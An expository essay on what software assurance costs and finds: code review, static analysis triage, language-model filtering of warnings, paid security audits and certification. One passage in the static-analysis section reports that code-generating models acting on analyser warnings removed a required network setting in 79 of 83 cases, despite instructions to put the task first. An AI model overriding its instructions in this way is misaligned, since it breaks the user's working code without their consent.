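Cisco's reviewers could expect to find about 15 defects an hour. At 300 to 500 lines an hour, that is 30 to 50 defects per 1,000 lines, compared with a median of 12 at Lucent. Differences in the code and in the meaning of "defect" may each explain some of the gap. At Lucent, Porter and colleagues counted only problems that broke a requirement or the design, or made the system inefficient. These were 18% of the issues from Lucent's meetings. Another 60% led only to changes in readability or coding style, and 22% led to no change.

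The more recent *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding from a classification of the changes that result from modern code review. Only 15% corrected what the program does. The rest improved its structure or documentation, which makes it easier to change later. Developers also use review to pass on knowledge, keep up with colleagues' work, and share responsibility for the code. Some reviewers approve a change on the understanding that the author will address their comments, and never check the result.

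A team can therefore benefit a lot from review even if reviewers find few bugs. However, review hours are hard to classify when comparing the effort of checking code with the effort of writing it. If four-fifths of the issues concern style and maintenance, much of the time that a project records as checking is spent improving how the code is written, and a formatting tool could do some of that work.

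### Security flaws

Reviewers find security flaws less reliably than you might expect from these general figures. When researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none found all seven. More experienced developers did not always do better, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested whether reviewers would notice a bug much like Alice's transfer of −100 dollars. They asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. In one version, an employee could buy a negative number of days off and receive money instead of paying it. In the other, an attacker could type a database command into an input field and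 have the program run it, an attack called SQL injection that security textbooks routinely cover.

Of the 80 reviewers shown code with the SQL injection flaw, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the 66 (21%) shown the flaw involving a negative number found it, although both flaws arise because the program doesn't check its input, and both are equally simple to fix. Braz and colleagues conclude that people recognise an attack they have seen before. About half of each group found an ordinary bug included in the same code as a control, so lack of effort does not explain the difference.

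The researchers then told all the reviewers that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Of the 52 who had missed the negative-number vulnerability, only 7 did. Some reviewers evidently knew enough to find the vulnerability but had not been thinking about security.

Adding reviewers would help only slowly. If each has a 21% chance of noticing the negative number, two together have a 38% chance, and it takes ten to reach 90%. Even these figures assume that reviewers miss flaws independently. They probably find some of the same flaws hard to spot, just as the separate teams who wrote versions of the same program made the same mistakes.

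Reminding reviewers to look for security flaws takes much less effort than adding another reviewer. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 150 people reviewed a change with two flaws: it wrote sensitive data to an error log, and it protected passwords with an outdated algorithm. Without instructions to focus on security, 3% of reviewers found the first flaw and 21% found the second. With them, 46% and 61% did. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in the code. The reminder may work less well in daily use, where reviewers see it on every change and there is usually nothing to find.

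Records from real projects fit these results. One analysis of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, found that only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws. Paul's *Improving The Effectiveness Of Peer Code Review In Identifying Security Defects* points out that Chromium, Mozilla and Qt all require review and still report many vulnerabilities after release. This alone is weak evidence about the detection rate, because nobody knows how many more there would have been without review, and many people look for flaws in popular browsers. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) found 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests in ten open-source projects, and concluded that review can identify common types of vulnerability. Several studies found that more reviewers make a project more secure, but an analysis of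 Chromium contradicted them.

### Reviewing code that an AI system wrote

In a survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9% of respondents said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, and only 10.9% said they trusted them more. It is less clear that this wariness makes them better reviewers.

Khojah and colleagues gave 32 software practitioners four short Python files to review while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all of the code before AI coding tools were common, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference came from the label alone. Participants' eyes rested on code for up to 60% longer when it carried the label. The jumps that eyes make between resting points get shorter when people read closely, but these stayed about the same, so by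 this measure the participants did not read the labelled code more thoroughly. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found.

The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. This is sensible, since the prompt is often the only record of what the user wanted. In an earlier experiment that Khojah and colleagues cite, reviewers who believed a machine had written a patch looked less at the code and more at the tests. This may be riskier, because if an agent wrote both, the tests may share the code's mistakes.

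Meta ran a controlled trial of a tool that drafted patches in response to reviewers' comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviews took longer when reviewers could see the patches, because they felt responsible for checking those too. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the patches on reviewers' screens, because checking them then fell mainly to the author of the change.

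Outside experiments, reviewers also seem to need more time for AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded human review for 84% of agent-written changes in popular public repositories, though some maintainers may have read them without leaving a comment. Other AI systems reviewed many of these changes. In tests for *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer caught 71.9% of known bugs.

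None of these studies measured whether people find a larger or smaller share of the defects in AI-written code than in human-written code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes a lack of formal research on how developers oversee coding agents. The closest evidence comes from developers judging code they had just produced with an AI assistant. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants knew the researchers would assess their code for security. No one's code was fully secure, with or without the assistant, yet most participants were confident that theirs was. The assistant made no significant difference to how well they judged their code's security.

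*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports on 14 sessions in which developers worked with AI coding tools. Only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One saw at once that the AI's code for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there was anything else to worry about, and the AI pointed out a denial-of-service risk that the developer had not considered. The remaining twelve either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

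## How much work do static analysis tools create and save?

A *static analyser* is a program that examines code for likely defects without running it. It is fast and applies the same rules to every file. Facebook's security analyser, Zoncolan, analyses 100 million lines in less than half an hour, according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019). But many of static analysers' warnings are false, and someone has to read each one to find out whether the defect is real.

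### How an analyser reads code

Some rules are easy to check because breaking them leaves a visible pattern in the code. If a program must release every lock it takes, the analyser follows each path from a lock operation and warns when it ends without an unlock.

Other defects depend on values. An analyser can't try every amount in the bank transfer function, so it keeps a range of possible values for each variable. At first the amount could be any signed 64-bit number. The check against the balance limits how high it can be, but it can still be negative. Subtracting a huge negative number could overflow, so the analyser gives a warning. This warning disappears once the programmer adds the check for a positive amount. A second warning remains, because adding money to the receiving account could overflow if that account already held about 92 quadrillion dollars, stored in cents. Neither warning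 identifies the possible theft. To detect that, someone would have to add the bank-specific rule that a payment must not make the payer richer.

Tracking less detail makes an analyser faster but causes mistakes. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a test program that stores a user's input in a table under one key, reads a harmless fixed text from another key, and puts that text into a system command. Two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, wrongly warn that a user could inject a command, because they track that user input went into the table and that something came out, but not which entry came out.

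Better engineering can reduce such mistakes but can't eliminate them. Suppose a program does a long calculation and then divides by zero. A warning about the division is right only if the calculation ever finishes, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. An analyser that always gives an answer must therefore sometimes warn wrongly or miss a defect. As Donaldson explains, a tool can avoid missing defects by considering more behaviours than the program really has, but this causes false alarms. Bessey and colleagues (2010) made the opposite choice for Coverity, their commercial analyser, as they describe in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*. It skips code that would cause too many false alarms, in extreme cases whole files, and misses any defects there.

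### The time per real defect

Sorting warnings into real and false is called *triage*. Its cost depends on how long each warning takes to check and on the tool's *precision*, the share of its warnings that are real:

$$\text{human time per real defect} = \frac{\text{time per warning}}{\text{precision}}$$

Checking 1,000 warnings at 10 minutes each takes 167 hours. If 20% of the warnings are real defects, finding each of those 200 defects takes an average of 50 minutes of checking.

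| Precision | Real defects in 1,000 warnings | Minutes per real defect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 200 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 200 | 50 |
| 50% | 500 | 20 |
| 80% | 800 | 12.5 |

Improving a very noisy tool therefore saves far more time per defect than improving a good one. The same arithmetic applies to anyone who checks defect reports, including open-source maintainers who receive false vulnerability reports.

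*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 433 warnings from the Chinese technology company Tencent, of which 105 were real. Employees said that checking a warning took about 10 minutes, and a second person re-checks every warning that the first judges false. That comes to 72 minutes of checking per real defect. The researchers had discarded many false alarms with incomplete records. With those included, over 90% of the warnings were false, and checking took more than three hours per real defect.

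Inspectors at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory needed 1.1 staff-hours to find a defect. If each warning from a static analyser takes 10 minutes to review, finding a defect with the analyser takes the same staff time when about 15% of its warnings are real defects. However, the analyser finds different defects and can't check whether a requirement makes sense.

### Why developers stop reading

Bessey and colleagues found that Coverity's customers tended to ignore the tool when more than about 30% of its warnings were false. The formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that people keep reading warnings however many are false. Customers also began to dismiss real defects that were hard to understand, which lowered their trust further. Coverity aimed for less than 20% false positives from its established checks, and usually preferred fewer false alarms to more bugs found. For years it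 didn't report concurrency errors, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, because many users couldn't follow the explanations.

Some customers rejected warnings that were clearly correct. One programmer insisted that the C standard allows writing one element past the end of an array. At another company, developers had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when a tool upgrade raised the count to 3,600, and their manager was furious. These accounts come from people who sold the tool, but Google and Facebook had similar problems and kept better records.

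In 2006 Google began running the analyser FindBugs on all its Java code every night. Sadowski and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, recall that few engineers looked at the results page. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of them and filed 1,746 bug reports, but fixed only 640 bugs. If each review took 10 minutes, they spent 23 minutes reviewing per bug report and 62 minutes per bug fixed.

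Google then moved its warnings to places where programmers would see them anyway. If a check is never wrong and the defect is easy to fix, Google's engineers fix every existing case and then make the compiler reject new ones. Less certain warnings appear during code review, on a platform called Tricorder. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful", and the Tricorder team turns off any analyser whose "Not useful" clicks exceed a 10% limit until its authors improve it. Sadowski and colleagues admit that the limit was somewhat arbitrary. In early 2018, Tricorder received more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks a day and 250 "Not useful" ones. About 95% of the clicks were therefore "Please fix", but the share of warnings that were useful could be lower, because a developer who ignores a warning may click nothing.

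Facebook has strong evidence that where an analyser reports issues affects whether developers fix them. It first ran its analyser Infer overnight on the whole Android codebase, and staff assigned 20 to 30 of the resulting issues to developers, who fixed almost none of them. Distefano and colleagues then had Infer comment on each code change during review, and developers fixed over 70% of the issues it reported. The analysis and its false-positive rate, which the team had thought was below 20%, were the same both times. When Facebook released Infer to the public, it said the fix rate was around 80%.

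Developers explained that an overnight list made them drop what they were doing and recall unfamiliar code, often written by somebody else, whereas during review they were already thinking about the change. This explanation is convincing, but timing may not account for the whole difference. The overnight lists included problems in old code, while the review comments covered only problems the change had introduced. Defects that have survived years of testing and use tend to be less important. In a Google survey, developers considered 74% of the issues the compiler flagged to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already in the codebase.

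Sadowski and colleagues list six reasons why engineers ignore analysers. A tool may be slow or separate from normal work. Its warnings may be hard to understand, hard to act on, or distrusted because of false alarms. The problem may never occur in practice, or the fix may be too expensive or risky.

Static analysis tools can catch many defects when developers act on their reports. By 2019, developers had fixed over 100,000 Infer issues before release, and Zoncolan detected 43% of Facebook's severe security bugs, more than manual security reviews or outside bug hunters. The work this saved is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many of the defects would have caused trouble.

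### Two meanings of "false positive"

A warning is factually false if the defect it describes can't occur. Google instead counts *effective false positives*, which are warnings that developers see and do nothing about. These include correct warnings that developers misunderstand, but not mistaken warnings that prompt a useful clean-up. The overflow warning about an account with 92 quadrillion dollars is factually true, but it would be an effective false positive at most banks because they would ignore it.

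A clearer warning can lower a tool's effective false-positive rate without any change to the analysis. One Google check warned programmers who passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week somebody complained that the warning was wrong, but it was always correct, because the function accepted only one of the usual placeholders. The complaints stopped after the team added this fact to the warning.

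Published false-positive rates also use different denominators. Sonar, which makes the analyser SonarQube, reports a rate of 3.2% for 2025, among 137 million issues on which users gave feedback. Xiong and Zhang ran SonarQube on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs of which about half are vulnerable, and it flagged 94.6% of the safe ones. Since it also flagged nearly all the vulnerable ones, 48% of the programs it flagged were safe. These results probably make the tool look worse than it is, because the benchmark's safe programs are meant to look dangerous. Sonar's figure is probably too low, since it depends on which issues users chose to judge and covers more than vulnerabilities.

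The triage formula needs the share of warnings that are real, and a benchmark can't supply it directly. If a fraction $b$ of programs is vulnerable, and a tool flags a fraction $r$ of those and a fraction $f$ of the safe ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

CodeQL flagged 97% of the vulnerable programs and 68% of the safe ones, which gives 60% precision. If only 1 program in 20 were vulnerable, its precision would fall to 7%, and finding each real defect would take 2 hours 24 minutes of triage instead of 17 minutes. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) cites earlier findings that developers expect fewer than 15–20% false positives before they will adopt a security analyser, and that more than 76% of such tools' warnings can be irrelevant to real vulnerabilities.

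### Language models as sorters

Using a language model to triage a warning cost between $0.001 and $0.12 at Tencent, and between $0.003 and $0.19 in Xiong and Zhang's tests. Language models remove most of the false alarms, but usually also discard some warnings about real defects.

| Test | False alarms removed | Real defects dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, Tencent, Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% |
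| Xiong and Zhang, OWASP Benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 22% |
| Xiong and Zhang, 50 C/C++ warnings, Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 |

Du and colleagues got poor results from simply asking a model whether a warning was real. In their best method, static analysis works out which conditions must hold for the program to reach the suspected defect, and the model judges whether they can all hold at once. Precision rose from 24% to between 83% and 93%, depending on the model. With Claude Opus 4, people would read about 112 warnings instead of 433. That saves over 50 hours at 10 minutes per warning but hides 13 real bugs, so it is worthwhile only if a hidden bug does less harm on average than losing about four hours of work, and a crash in a payment system can easily do more.

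The same model might be better used to explain warnings than to filter them. Du and colleagues say that its written explanations cut the time to check a warning from about 10 minutes to 3. If people read all 433 warnings with explanations, they would spend about 12 minutes per real defect, the same as with filtering, and no real defects would be filtered out. However, a reader might accept a wrong explanation.

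Overall dismissal rates hide large differences between kinds of defect. On the OWASP Benchmark, Xiong and Zhang's best system dismissed 1% of the real SQL injection flaws but 84.5% of the cases of weak hashing, where the code scrambles data with an outdated algorithm. It tended to treat weak hashing as a matter of good practice. High scores for removing false alarms can also be misleading. In a test on 50 warnings from real Java projects, one system built on GPT-5 recognised 28 of 30 false alarms, the best result in that test, but also dismissed 12 of 18 real vulnerabilities.

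Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* that dismissing a warning is harder than confirming one, because dismissing it means claiming that the bug can't occur in any possible run. Their example from an Android audio driver resembles Alice's transfer of −100 dollars. The code rejects any number above 16, then uses the number to control how far it writes into a list of 16 items. A large negative number passes the check, but it can turn into 17 when the program shortens it from 64 bits to 32, so the code writes past the end of the list. Both a model and a human reviewer had dismissed this warning because the check is right beside the write and looks sufficient.

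In the EVIDENT system, a language model writes a small program that sets up the conditions around the suspicious code, and a precise static analyser, not the model, then determines whether the error can occur there. Automatic checks look for signs that the model has left out dangerous inputs. On 200 warnings from Android drivers, 40 of them real, EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 removed 64% of the false alarms and no real bugs. Methods that let the same model decide removed more false alarms and scored higher on overall accuracy, but missed 27.5–45% of the bugs. If checking each warning takes 10 minutes, EVIDENT cuts the time per real defect from 50 minutes to about 25. Forty bugs is a small sample, and even if they are typical, the true miss rate could be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence).

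Models are also misled more by false reassurance than by false warnings. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions with analyser notes, some of which were invented. False notes that a safety check was present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Telling models to be careful didn't reliably help. Having the model verify each note in a separate step recovered 12 percentage points of accuracy for one model, with a smaller and less certain gain for another.

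Some systems skip triage and send warnings straight to the model that writes the code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that about half of the working programs flagged in one benchmark were secure. Developers usually ignore warnings they think are wrong, which leaves the code intact, but the models often acted on such warnings. In 79 of 83 cases, they removed a network setting that the task required, even though their instructions said to put the task first. Without that setting, a server can work on the programmer's own machine and fail only after deployment. On another benchmark, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs, so fixing everything they reported would still leave nearly all of those programs insecure.

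## What does a professional security audit cost, and what does it find?

Colleagues and automatic tools miss many vulnerabilities, so some projects pay outside specialists to search for them. Such an audit usually takes weeks of expert time. Few audit firms publish their prices, but open-source projects and blockchain organisations often disclose what they pay, because donors or token holders have to approve the spending.

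### An audit from start to finish

Millions of people use OpenVPN, a program that encrypts traffic between computers. Four researchers from the firm Security Research Labs audited version 2.7 over 16 weeks, finishing in March 2026. In *OpenVPN 2.7 security audit*, Heuse describes how he and his colleagues did the audit.

Before an audit starts, the auditors and the client agree on its scope, including the exact version of the code. OpenZeppelin, a firm that audits blockchain software, asks for a draft of the code three weeks ahead and the final version one week ahead. Once the scope was set, the OpenVPN auditors built a *threat model*, a list of plausible attacks. They worked with the developers to map the program's components and the points where untrusted data enters. They wrote down specific attacks, such as a local user sending crafted messages to a Windows service that runs with the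 system's highest privileges, and rated each for feasibility and severity to decide which code to read first.

The auditors found most of the issues by reading the code. They also wrote three fuzzers for parts of the program that outsiders can reach and that nobody had fuzzed before, ran static analysers with custom rules, and finally used an AI model to look for anything they had missed through fatigue. They reported each flaw as soon as they found it and checked the developers' fixes. OpenVPN had fixed 14 of the 18 issues before the audit ended.

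One issue was critical. When a message arrives, an OpenVPN server computes the session number it should carry and compares it with the number in the message. The comparison function returns zero if they match, but the code treated any result other than zero as a match. The server tries several possible keys in turn, and at least one of them always fails to match, so the check accepted every message. An attacker could flood a server with forged messages until it ran out of resources. Honest users could still connect, which helps explain why the mistake lasted almost four years.

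If all four auditors worked full time, they spent 64 person-weeks, or nearly 13 for each of the five issues they rated medium or critical.

### Four audits of one program

In 2019, four firms audited RandomX, the calculation that computers must perform to add transactions to the cryptocurrency Monero. Arweave, another blockchain project, paid for the first audit. Monero's supporters paid for the other three after Chu (2019) asked them for money in *RandomX Audits*, which listed the prices.

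| Firm | Price | Person-days | Price per day | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | paid by Arweave | 10 | – | 2 low, 1 informational |
| Kudelski Security | $18,094 | 6 | $3,016 | 13 observations, no vulnerabilities |
| X41 D-Sec | $46,903 | 30 | $1,563 | 4 medium, 11 without direct security impact |
| Quarkslab | $52,800 | 32 | $1,650 | minor inconsistencies |

X41 D-Sec found four medium-severity vulnerabilities in RandomX at a cost of about $11,700 each, or $29,400 each if the price includes all three audits that Monero's supporters funded. None of the four affected Monero as it was configured. According to X41's *RandomX Audit* (2019), they would appear only if someone changed RandomX's settings, for example to allow longer programs.

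The firms disagreed less than the table suggests. One of the three findings in Trail of Bits' *RandomX* (2019) was that the adjustable settings were brittle, which the firm rated informational. X41 found four ways that what appears to be the same weakness could corrupt memory or make the program jump to the wrong place, and rated each medium. Trail of Bits, Kudelski and X41 all noticed weaknesses in how RandomX generates pseudo-random data, but only Trail of Bits counted this as a vulnerability. The number of findings therefore depends partly on how the firm classifies what it notices.

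Time also made a difference. None of X41's four vulnerabilities appears among the 13 observations in Kudelski Security's *RandomX Security Audit* (2019), which one person produced in six days. Kudelski said it was less certain about the component that translates RandomX programs into machine code, where X41 found two of its four vulnerabilities. Quarkslab read the other three reports before it started and concentrated on areas they had covered less. It found that the earlier auditors had already considered every attack it could think of. Its 32 days of work produced almost no findings, which was the best evidence that the first three audits were effective.

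### Price per week, per line and per serious flaw

Blockchain audits now cost more per day. In 2023, OpenZeppelin offered the lending service Venus 24 researcher-weeks, plus 12 days for checking fixes, for $554,400. That is $4,200 a day, or 2.7 times X41's rate in 2019. Aave Labs, which develops a larger lending service, budgeted $1.5 million for checking the service's fourth version and used about 345 audit-days, which comes to at most $4,350 a day. The audits alone probably cost less, because the budget also covered mathematical proofs and a public contest. Aave Labs puts a typical single audit at 30 to 60 days, which would cost $130,000 to $260,000 at $4,350 a day.

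The nearest thing to a standard for the price per line is a guide from the Security Alliance, which describes its figures as incredibly rough. It allows two to five weeks for 1,000 to 4,000 lines of blockchain code, or 500 to 800 lines a week. If one researcher does the work at OpenZeppelin's weekly price of $23,100, an audit costs $29 to $46 per line. The real price could be much lower or higher, since the guide's range for a week is $1,000 to $60,000.

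An auditor who covers 800 lines in a 40-hour week reads 20 lines an hour, while the usual advice for everyday code review is 300 to 500 lines an hour. Auditing the hypothetical 5,000-line payment module would take 6 to 10 weeks and cost $144,000 to $231,000. The audit time would add about 14% to 23% to the team's ten person-months of design and writing, but it is roughly 28 to 44 times the nine hours a user would need to produce the module with an AI agent.

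Clients may also have to pay for a re-check after repairs. Sherlock's *Smart Contract Audit Pricing* prices each one at $5,000 to $20,000 and advises nearly every project to budget for one. Sherlock sells audits, but the OpenVPN audit also gives a reason to check fixes, since a repair to a comparison can easily be wrong in the other direction. Developers also spend time on minor findings. Van Gulik, writing for the Apache open-source foundation, says that reports often contain many minor issues and one or two serious ones, and that only the serious ones clearly justify an urgent response from volunteers.

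The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranges audits, has the broadest figures on the cost per flaw. Montazery (2024), in *Improving Security Posture of Critical Open Source Projects*, gives an average of $74,000 per audit and 257 high- or medium-severity findings fixed, from 100 projects that were complete, in progress or planned. If all 100 had been complete, each of these findings would have cost about $29,000. The true figure is lower, because some projects had not yet produced any findings. OSTIF (2025) gives a much lower figure of "a few thousand dollars" to find a vulnerability, which is plausible if minor ones count. Montazery (2023) reports that audits of 15 cloud-computing projects in 2023 produced over 200 findings with some security impact. At $74,000 per audit, that is at most about $5,500 per finding.

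Serious flaws cost far more to find in code that experts have already searched. Compound, another blockchain lending service, paid OpenZeppelin $4 million a year as its standing auditor. In the year to June 2025, OpenZeppelin (2025) identified six critical vulnerabilities, which works out to about $667,000 each. That figure overstates the cost of each discovery, because the fee also paid for more than 40 audits and the review of over 180 proposed changes. Compound might still consider the fee good value, since it lost about $50 million worth of its tokens in a 2021 incident.

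### What a clean report leaves open

X41 makes "no claim for full coverage", and ChainSecurity warns clients that an audit has a fixed time limit and can't uncover all vulnerabilities.

OpenVPN's history shows that this is more than legal caution. In 2017, shortly after two audits of its code were published, Vranken reported four severe vulnerabilities that both had missed (*4 remote vulnerabilities in OpenVPN*, 2017). One let a client exhaust the server's memory and, in some circumstances, perhaps take control of the machine. Vranken had worked unpaid, and argued in *The OpenVPN post-audit bug bonanza* (2017) that commissioning an audit isn't always the best way to find vulnerabilities. When Trail of Bits audited OpenVPN in 2023, the inverted comparison had been in the code since May 2022, but nobody reported it until Security Research Labs did.

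Heuse doesn't blame the earlier auditors. Developers had added a lot of code since 2023, including parts of the Windows service where his team found over a third of its issues. He also credits his team's range of skills. Two members studied the Windows service as closely as the others studied the encryption, while encryption specialists might have treated the service as routine supporting code. These factors could reasonably explain much of the difference in findings, but not the critical flaw, which was already there in 2023.

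Repeated audits of almost the same code can keep finding flaws. Unruggable, which makes software for verifying data from other blockchains, commissioned three reviews in a row between late 2024 and early 2025. The first found two medium-severity issues, both in the component that handles a blockchain called Scroll. Five invited auditors then found two more, one in the same component. A last check by a member of the first team found a fifth. Estimating the remaining defects from the overlap between reviewers doesn't work here, because Unruggable fixed each batch of flaws before the next review.

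An audit also doesn't cover code that developers write afterwards. The documentation for an earlier version of Compound lists nine audits by two respected firms, as well as a formal verification. These didn't prevent the loss of $50 million in September 2021. Until then, according to The Defiant, community members who proposed changes had to arrange the audits themselves. After the loss, Compound hired a standing auditor to review changes as they came in.

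### Four techniques, little overlap

Auditors combine several techniques because each one finds different flaws. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared four techniques on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. In exploratory testing, people attack the running system in whatever way occurs to them. In systematic testing, they write test cases from a security standard and then carry them out. The other two techniques were static analysers and dynamic tools, which attack the running system automatically.

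| Technique | Vulnerabilities | More severe ones | Found by no other technique | Found per hour, students' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Systematic testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Dynamic tools | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static analysers | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

Together, the techniques found 1,033 different vulnerabilities, but more than one technique found only 30 of these (3%). The static analysers had just one vulnerability in common with the other techniques, an error page that revealed too much about the system. A project that used only static analysers would have found more vulnerabilities than with any other single technique, but would have missed more than half of the severe ones.

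The hourly rates are much less certain than the overlap. They come from student teams, who reported their own hours. When the researchers used the static analysers themselves, they found an estimated 18 to 32 vulnerabilities an hour, far more than the students found with any technique. Elder and colleagues were repeating an earlier study of three smaller medical systems. In that study, exploratory testing was the slowest technique, finding 0 to 0.4 vulnerabilities an hour, and dynamic tools were the fastest, finding 22 to 71.

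Part of this reversal probably comes from different ways of counting. On OpenMRS, the dynamic tools gave about 34 correct warnings for every distinct vulnerability, and the earlier researchers seem to have counted every warning. The number of testers also helped exploratory testing. On OpenMRS, 62 students tried it, and a hundred of the flaws they found were of the same kind, a way to plant a script in a page that other users will open. These studies don't reliably rank the techniques by speed, but they do show that dropping any of them will leave some flaws unfound.

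### Paying per finding

An auditor who charges by the week earns the same whether or not there is anything to find. Some projects pay for results instead. A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to reward anyone who reports a vulnerability, usually in software already in use. An *audit contest* runs for a fixed period, often before release, and divides a prize pool among the participants according to the severity of what they find. *Smart Contract Audit Cost in 2027*, published by Sherlock, which runs such contests, presents them as paying only for validated findings, but leaves out the time the client spends dealing with reports.

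Aave's fourth version went through a six-week security contest on Sherlock in late 2025 and early 2026. Aave Labs counted more than 900 participants and 950 submissions, none of them a critical or high-severity finding. Tencent's staff take 10 minutes to check a warning from a static analyser. At that rate, judging 950 submissions would take about 160 hours, though a written account of an attack on a financial system probably takes longer to check.

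The absence of serious findings is encouraging, especially since Aave Labs later ran three AI tools on this version and the previous one, and they found no critical or high-severity issues either. But a client has little control over the search in a contest, whereas in a paid audit it can insist that someone read the tedious parts of the code. Contest participants choose which files to read and can leave whenever they think the prize isn't worth their time. The best of them may leave early if several respected firms have already audited the code.

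To discourage poor reports, Aave's proposed bounty on Sherlock requires a $250 stake with each submission rated high or critical. *Bug Bounty Program on Sherlock* defends this as a way to save reviewers' time. Suppose that an invalid report forfeits the stake, a valid one earns a reward $R$, and the submitter thinks it has a chance $p$ of being valid. Submitting pays on average when

$$pR > 250(1-p).$$

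For a reward of $10,000, that is any chance above 2.4%. The stake deters people who submit hundreds of machine-written guesses, but a researcher who sees a 5% chance of being right will still submit a report, and someone will have to read it. Volunteer projects have fewer people to do this. OSTIF argues that bounties don't guarantee quality and send maintainers too many useless reports, increasingly from AI. OSTIF competes with bounties for the same money, but anyone who has to sort reports will recognise the problem.

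### Buying something you can't judge

A client who receives a clean report can't tell whether the code is sound or the auditors were careless. Suppose a careful audit is worth $100,000 to a client and a hurried one $40,000, and half the firms on the market are careful. A client who can't tell them apart will pay at most $70,000, the average of the two values. If careful work costs $80,000 to provide, the careful firms lose money on every sale and leave the market or start to hurry. Clients then expect hurried work and pay only $40,000. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American term for a bad used car.

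One sign of this pressure is a complaint from the chief executive of Runtime Verification, an audit firm, that timelines have become "a race to the bottom", though the firm has an interest in saying so because it charges for longer audits. Compound is a more concrete example. It renewed OpenZeppelin's $4 million contract in June 2025, then invited competing bids and in August approved a $2 million budget for three other firms. Compound DAO's *Finalize Security Service Provider Engagement (2025)* (2025) promises this saving with no loss of quality. The selection criteria included expertise, methods, reputation and price, but not the share of flaws that each firm misses, because nobody knows it. Even a year's results may not show whether quality has fallen. If the new firms find three critical vulnerabilities where OpenZeppelin found six, they may be less thorough, or Compound's developers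 may have made fewer mistakes.

Reputation helps because a firm whose clients keep losing money will find it harder to win new ones. OpenZeppelin told Compound's voters that the service had lost nothing to security exploits during the contract year. But attackers may not have found the flaws that remained, and a good auditor can be unlucky. Published reports are more useful, since an expert can see how deeply the auditors looked. Some buyers therefore consult experts. OSTIF advises open-source projects on choosing auditors. For a new audit costing about $150,000, *FCMP++ Integration Audit* (j-berman, 2026) proposed that Monero's researchers discuss the candidates in their meetings and choose an auditor separately for each of three phases, which would let them replace a weak firm after the first phase.

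Making auditors liable for what they miss would give them a stronger reason to be careful, but a small firm could go bankrupt before paying. A loss like Compound's in 2021 is more than twelve times its former auditor's annual fee. If an auditor had a 2% chance each year of missing a flaw that cost the client $50 million, full liability would add $1 million a year to its expected costs. Compound's new contracts instead let it stop payments, with 60 days' notice, if the service is poor. This limits what Compound pays a bad auditor but doesn't recover money an attacker has taken.

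## What do Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certificates cost, and how long do they take?

Governments often insist on a certificate when they buy products whose security they can't judge themselves. A private laboratory compares the product with a published standard, and a public body checks the laboratory's work. The international *Common Criteria* standard covers all kinds of security products, such as firewalls, operating systems and smartcards. *FIPS 140* is a US standard for *cryptographic modules*, the parts of a product that encrypt data and manage the keys.

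### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The vendor first writes a *security target*, a document that lists the product's claimed security functions and the conditions in which it will run. The laboratory evaluates the product only against this document. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the work from his time at an accredited US laboratory. The evaluator sets up the device by following the vendor's guide, then spends most of the time trying to make it accept things it should refuse, such as wrong passwords. If the target lists twelve encryption options, the evaluator tries each one and may find that only nine work. A government body reviews the laboratory's confidential report and issues the certificate, which other members of a group of more than thirty countries may recognise.

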